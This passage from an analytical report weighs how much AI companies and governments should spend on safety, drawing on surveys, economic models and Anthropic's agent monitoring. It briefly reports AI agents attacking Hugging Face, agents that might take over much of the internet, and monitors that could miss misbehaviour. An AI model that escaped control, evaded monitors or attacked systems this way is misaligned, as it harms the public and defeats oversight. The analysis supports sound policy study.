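AI companies can reply that a separate safety budget leaves out most of the work that makes a model safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the danger of misuse depends on which safeguards developers build and how they test them. The danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back. Companies do much of this work while making and running their products.

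Monitoring at Anthropic is an example. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were active at once on the company's most heavily used internal platform. Park reports that monitors covered all the agent activity that Anthropic measured and blocked 0.002 per cent of it. People reviewed about 50 cases a week, according to Park. If Anthropic counts the monitors as part of running its systems, the 6 per cent excludes their compute.

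The very low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors miss a lot. Park explains that to tell which, Anthropic would have to publish how often its monitors catch known misbehaviour and let independent testers try to get past them. Safety built into ordinary work may be real and valuable, but outsiders cannot credit a company for it without such evidence.

Companies also make sacrifices that do not appear in any budget. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic. Amodei listed choices that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model, blocking many biology requests, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon. He defended the company's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading developer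 shows that responsible methods work and rivals have to match them.

Such costs can be large. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. If delaying a model by four weeks reduced that revenue by 5 per cent over those weeks, the delay would cost about $260 million, two-thirds of the estimated cost of safety compute for half a year. But nobody outside the company can verify what it would have earned without the delay, and a delay may also have commercial reasons, such as a shortage of chips.

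Calvin listed evidence to the contrary, including compute deals worth $500 billion, heavy use of compute to speed up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped the company's commitments to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei replied that the compute deals and the research were ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown, and that the policy needed to be flexible. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

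Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic's sacrifices were real and costly, but considers its safety culture inadequate. He also thinks the share filing plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. He thinks the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this, and will slow down only if the whole industry does.

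The disagreement would be easier to judge if Anthropic repeated its July measurement every quarter with the same definitions. According to the filing, demand for the company's compute has usually exceeded supply, so compute used for safety research is compute that customers or capability researchers wanted. A safety share that held steady through a severe chip shortage would be much better evidence of the company's priorities than one week's figure.

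## Estimates of the risk and models of how much to spend

A company that devotes 6 per cent of its research compute to safety spends too little only if spending more would prevent harm greater than the extra cost. That depends on how large the danger is, how much the extra money would reduce it and who would suffer the harm. AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe is 5 per cent. That is high enough to justify very large sums if safety work is even moderately effective, but nobody has measured how effective it is.

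### Surveys of researchers, forecasters and the public

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, about 15 per cent of those they invited. In one version of a question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

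About two-thirds of these researchers thought that very advanced AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. About 70 per cent wanted safety research to be given higher priority. More than half thought that AI's potential to spread misinformation or strengthen authoritarian control deserved substantial or extreme concern. These answers support spending more on safety, but they don't show how much more.

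The low response rate could have skewed the mean a lot. If the people who did not reply would have given a mean of 5 per cent, the mean for everyone invited would be about 7 per cent instead of 16. Results also differ greatly between groups.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 0.4% | Not stated |
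| AI specialists in the same tournament | The same | About 3% | Not stated |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| 59 people at an AI safety gathering, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, before it began | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 50.5% |

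People who attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, so the bottom two rows are poor evidence of what experts or the public think. Individual answers vary even more than the medians. In the tournament, the middle 90 per cent of non-zero estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

The wording of a survey question can affect estimates even more than the choice of respondents. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which a change of wording altered people's estimates of existential risk by a factor of 750,000, enough to turn 5 per cent into 1 in 15 million. Most people have no practice in estimating very small probabilities, so public surveys are more useful for finding out whether people are worried than for getting a number to put in a model.

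The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2026 the institute repeated a question it had first asked the panel in 2025, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question helps separate real changes of opinion from effects of wording.

### Estimates for particular dangers

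Estimates of extinction risk reveal little about the risks to elections or from cyberattacks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 separate dangers in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated the chance that each danger would cause a catastrophe within five years, first if no new safeguards were added and then if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

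| Danger | No new safeguards (95% range for the mean) | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (17–26%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15–28%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12–25%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12–22%) | 7% |
| False information that AI spreads by accident | 12.8% (9–18%) | 5–10% |

The experts therefore thought that sensible precautions would remove about 40 per cent of the danger from concentrated power and nearly 60 per cent of the danger from competition. But Saeri and colleagues did not say what the precautions would include or cost, so each expert may have imagined something different. Their answers don't show how much a billion dollars spent on precautions would reduce either danger.

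In this study, a "catastrophe" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to something like democracy. It could therefore be much smaller than extinction. Hurricane Katrina, for example, cost more than $100 billion. The probabilities can't be added together, because one event, such as a cyberattack by a dangerous model, could count under several headings.

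The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reviews evidence instead of polling people. It concluded that in experiments, text written by AI can change beliefs as effectively as human writing, but that AI was not yet widely used for manipulation. It found that criminals and state-linked hackers were already using AI, and left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It noted that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The report came out in February, before the summer's break-ins by AI agents, so its account of security is partly out of date.

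### Charles Jones's model of spending

Economists can estimate how much to spend on reducing a risk by combining an estimate of the risk with the value people place on their lives. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the population. If AI is at least as dangerous, giving up a similar share of GDP to reduce its risk might be reasonable.

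The calculation depends on the value of a statistical life, which measures how much people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people each pay $100 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use a value of around $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

In the model, a typical person has income *y*, spends *x* on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, *c = y − x*. Consumption brings wellbeing *u(c)*. AI then kills everyone with probability *δ(x)*, which falls as *x* rises. A person who survives enjoys future wellbeing *V*, which the model multiplies by *β*, a number slightly below 1, because people value the future less than the present. The person chooses *x* to make the following sum as large as possible:

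*u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV*

Spending slightly more costs *u′(c)*, the wellbeing from the last bit of consumption. It gains *−δ′(x)βV*, the fall in risk multiplied by the value of surviving. At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

*u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV*

Let *s* be the share of income spent on prevention, so that *x/c* equals *s/(1 − s)*. Multiplying both sides by *x* and dividing by *u′(c)c* gives:

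*s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v*

Here *v* is the discounted value of the person's remaining life, in years of consumption, and *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. If the risk is 1 per cent, *v* is 180 and *η* is 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so Jones suggests spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

The full version replaces *η* with an explicit account of what money can do.

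| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *δ₀* | Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% |
| *φ* | Share of the risk that spending could ever remove | 50% |
| *ξ* | Share of that removable risk that one full year's GDP would remove | 50% |
| *T* | Years until the danger arrives | 10 |

After *T* years of spending a share *s* of GDP, the remaining risk is *δ₀[(1 − φ) + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)]*. Jones also lowers the value of life to $7.5 million, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live will have only 30 left in a decade. With these inputs, he calculates that it is best to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Over the decade, this would total 1.58 years of GDP, remove two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction.

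### When the answer falls to zero

The 15.8 per cent figure looks too high when converted to dollars. With average consumption of $56,000, it comes to about $88,000 per person over ten years. That spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 if a life is worth $7.5 million, so each person would pay more than three times what the protection is worth. This happens because the formula measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts only one of the ten years of spending.

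Jones avoids this mismatch in a rougher calculation. It takes the $100,000 that a person would pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk and spreads that sum over 10 to 20 years. The result is 5 to 10 per cent of GDP a year, but only if the money removes the whole risk. The right-hand column below shows the results of solving the full model again with every year's cost counted.

| Change to the baseline | Jones's formula, share of GDP a year | With every year's cost counted |
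|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of it | 12.5% | 0 |
| Life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| Life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
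| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| People also value one future generation | 29.5% | 2.7% |

With every year counted, the best level of spending is zero whenever the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. At the baseline it buys about 42 cents' worth, so the best level is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent, which is below the median estimate in the 2023 survey of researchers. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP across them and was zero in a third. Those simulations use the same formula, so their average is probably too high as well.

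A zero in the table depends on a pessimistic guess about how much the first few billion dollars would reduce the risk, so it doesn't show that current safety budgets are large enough. In Jones's baseline, $10 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in a million. But 340 million American lives at $7.5 million each are worth $2,550 trillion, so $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by 4 in a million. A programme slightly more than three times as effective as Jones assumed would therefore be worth its cost, even with a 1 per cent risk.

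The cheapest precautions may well be that effective, since outside funders spend far less than $10 billion a year and some obvious work remains undone. Setting *η* at 0.01 in the formula reflects this better, because it makes the first dollars much more productive than later ones. The result is 1.8 per cent of GDP, which spread over ten years is 0.18 per cent a year, or about $50 billion a year for the United States.

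None of this requires concern for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments could not use an argument that demanded extreme sacrifices from people alive today for future generations.

### What people pay to prevent other disasters

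Governments may value lives less when a threat affects everyone at once. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tests this with asteroids, which, like AI, can destroy a city or a civilisation. She estimates that about $3 billion of US spending lowered the ten-year chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that prevents about 4,000 expected deaths at a cost of roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the value per life that Jones uses. If AI policy used that lower value, even Jones's original formula would give zero spending at the baseline.

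People may care about preventing extinction even though governments spend little on it. In a 2023 poll, only 9 per cent of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Chevalier suggests that voters find it hard to judge very small probabilities, and so put little pressure on governments to spend more. AI risk is probably even harder for them to judge, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while AI experts' estimates of the danger differ by factors of thousands.

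Chevalier also questions whether losing everyone is only as bad as the sum of losing each person. It could be worse, because it ends every family, language and culture and leaves nobody to rebuild. Some philosophers doubt that extinction is bad at all. A standard value of life, which is estimated from people's choices about things like car safety, can't settle how bad extinction would be.

### Li Gan's model of compute

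Jones treats safety as something that people buy with money. In the November 2026 model of a single company, Gan asks how to divide a fixed supply of compute. The company starts by using 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent for serving customers. As in Gan's model of racing companies, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed and ends when AI outperforms top human experts.

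In this model, every month that people use a capable AI system gives it another opportunity to escape control, and every gain in capability adds some danger, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. Half of this learning comes from AI systems already in use and needs no dedicated compute. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute, so nearly tripling that share from 5 to 14.8 per cent speeds up learning overall by only 36 per cent.

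If all that extra compute comes from customers, their share falls from 45 to 35.2 per cent. Gan assumes that the value they receive is also proportional to the square root of their compute, so they lose 11.5 per cent of it. The table shows the results of different schedules with the same loss to customers, starting from a 75 per cent chance of losing control.

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
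|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| 25.8% early on, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, then falling in steps | 51% |

Early safety work achieves more because the knowledge gained reduces risk at every later stage. Customers also lose less, since the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them at that point. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the best of these schedules lowers it to 14 per cent.

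The fall from 25 to 14 per cent depends on several assumptions. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 per cent, or from 25 to 10 per cent in the lower-risk case. The model therefore assumes that safety research works well, and calculates how best to use it. It also assumes that safety work doesn't speed up capability, that a regulator can monitor and control how the company uses its compute, and that the danger ends once AI reaches the top level. When Gan let the danger continue after that point in the 75 per cent case, the chance of catastrophe under a fixed schedule was 99 per cent.

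The model also doesn't determine how much customers should give up. Gan chose the 11.5 per cent limit, and tripling it would lower the risk from 51 to about 34 per cent. Deciding whether the higher limit is worthwhile would require putting a value on avoiding the catastrophe, as Jones does.

Gan's results are more useful for deciding where the extra compute should come from. Taking it from capability research delays better products but also gives safety researchers more time. Capability research becomes the cheaper source once it uses more than 64 per cent of a company's compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Anthropic may be above that threshold, but the 73 per cent in its accounts for early 2026 covers free users and internal work as well as research.

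### Slowing down to gain time

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed slowing capability research for a similar reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for alignment research. He thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI might go wrong. He changed his mind after AI began to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

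Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. In November, Amodei added principles for legislation but still called a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

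In Gan's model, slowing down would increase the risk if safety researchers learned nothing, because people would use dangerous AI models for longer before the period of danger ended. A year's delay would also be hard to achieve while compute keeps growing. Halving capability research's share would postpone the final stage by only 4.1 months. By the same equations, a 12-month delay would require cutting its share from 50 to about 8 per cent.

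One of Amodei's proposals is that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that this would delay AI able to do nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months, with a lot of uncertainty. That is less than half of the one-year delay Amodei wants. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version would cause a delay of about four weeks if it stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress.

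Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development. Because the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he considers an international agreement necessary and favours pausing AI research while governments negotiate. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how quickly safety research can succeed. Gan's model can't settle that because Gan had to assume an answer, and no survey can settle it either. Better evidence would come from giving researchers specific problems, such as finding hidden goals in test models, and measuring how much an extra six months of work improves their results.

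### Harm that falls on outsiders

Companies may not spend more on safety even if doing so would benefit society. Suppose a company could spend $1 billion to lower the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one percentage point. This would prevent $5 billion in damage on average. If the company and its shareholders would bear only 5% of the damage, their share of the benefit would be $250 million, less than the $1 billion spent. Economists call the rest of the damage an external cost because it falls on people who had no part in the decision.

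The experts Saeri and colleagues consulted described a similar mismatch. They rated AI users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the dangers, but gave developers and governments the most responsibility for preventing them. Aviation and medicines have the same mismatch, but strict standards and liability push companies in those industries to protect the public. Saeri and colleagues think comparable rules for AI are missing or only beginning.

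Competition makes the problem worse, since a company that slows down bears all the losses from doing so while its rivals share the benefit. The employees who warned in July 2026 about accelerating capabilities also urged the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies' leaders increasingly saw the case for slowing down, but that none could risk doing so alone.

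Countries are also tempted to rely on safety research that others pay for, and Chevalier expects some to do so. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so most of the lives its safety research might save are abroad. Chevalier also warns that if one country restrained its AI industry, poorer countries might take more risks to gain the economic benefits.

Markets reward some safety work. Customers will pay for an AI agent that doesn't delete their files, and Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of its safety practices, and that this pushed other companies to copy them. These rewards are strongest when customers or staff can see the benefit, and much weaker for precautions against a biological attack on strangers, because success would leave no visible sign.

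Making companies pay for the harm they cause would strengthen the incentive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and agrees with Amodei's view that companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, but liability cannot ensure safety without regulation. A company with $100 billion of assets can't pay for $1 trillion of damage, and no court could compensate anyone after extinction or a successful coup. Governments could instead require insurance or minimum safety work before a disaster happens. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips and spending the revenue on safety research, which would slow development slightly and provide money that doesn't depend on donors.

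### Weak research, scarce staff and other budgets

A government doesn't need to be confident that research will succeed to justify funding it, though more money achieves little if the research is poor. Suppose a ten-year, $100 billion programme has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. On average, it lowers the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. At $7.5 million per life, that is worth $255 billion to Americans alone. This benefit would be less than the programme's cost if the chance of success were below about 4 per cent, so evidence that a whole line of research had stopped producing results would be a good reason to cut it.

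Jones's model also leaves out the shortage of trained researchers, because the full amount can be spent from the first year. One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion, enough to employ nearly a million people at $300,000 each. About 1,100 people held dedicated safety jobs in 2025. If the model included hiring and training, the recommended budget would probably start lower and rise steadily.

Safety research can also increase risk by making AI more capable. Suppose a project cuts a 5 per cent risk by a tenth, or 0.5 percentage points, but also brings dangerous models forward by several months. If the lost time adds 0.6 percentage points, the project increases the overall risk. This is a stronger objection to general work on making models follow instructions than to defences such as vaccines or faster software repairs, which do little to speed up AI.

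Some of those defences already have their own budgets. Health agencies prepare for epidemics and banks pay to protect their networks, so comparing an ideal budget only with spending labelled "AI safety" exaggerates the shortfall. Total spending may still be too low, but existing defences may have used up the cheapest ways to reduce a danger. If a city already monitors its sewage for viruses, another monitoring station will help less than the first did, while a test for hidden loyalties in AI models may have no existing budget.

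### Why deaths are a poor measure of lost democracy

Death is the only disaster in Jones's model, so it gives no weight to the possibility that a leader could use AI to end free elections without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues tried to include political harm by placing authoritarian lock-in, a dictatorship that people cannot remove, at the same level as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. They acknowledge that it might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

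An analyst could instead estimate how much worse life would be under a permanent dictatorship. If it made the rest of a person's life worth 10 per cent less, the loss would be $750,000 per person at Jones's value. Removing a 2 per cent risk of that outcome would be worth $15,000 to each American, or about $5 trillion in total. If the loss were 1 per cent instead of 10, the total would fall to about $500 billion. No good evidence favours either percentage. Economists can infer the value of a life from the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs, but they have no similar market data for small changes in the risk of dictatorship.

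In Jones's model, the typical person both pays for protection and benefits from it. But a leader who wants to seize power would gain from the outcome that everyone else wants to prevent, and might also control the safety budget. Extra money could then pay for surveillance in the name of security. By default, the model also leaves out later generations, although people born under a lasting dictatorship would lose a choice their grandparents had.

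Governments could set a limit on the risk, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per decade that AI helps someone overturn an elected government, and look for the cheapest safeguards that meet it. They would then not need to put a monetary value on democracy. Engineers use limits of this kind for dams and nuclear plants, where they can estimate how often a valve fails from data on thousands of valves. It is harder to estimate how often the safeguards against an AI-enabled coup would fail, because they include courts, auditors and soldiers who have never faced one.
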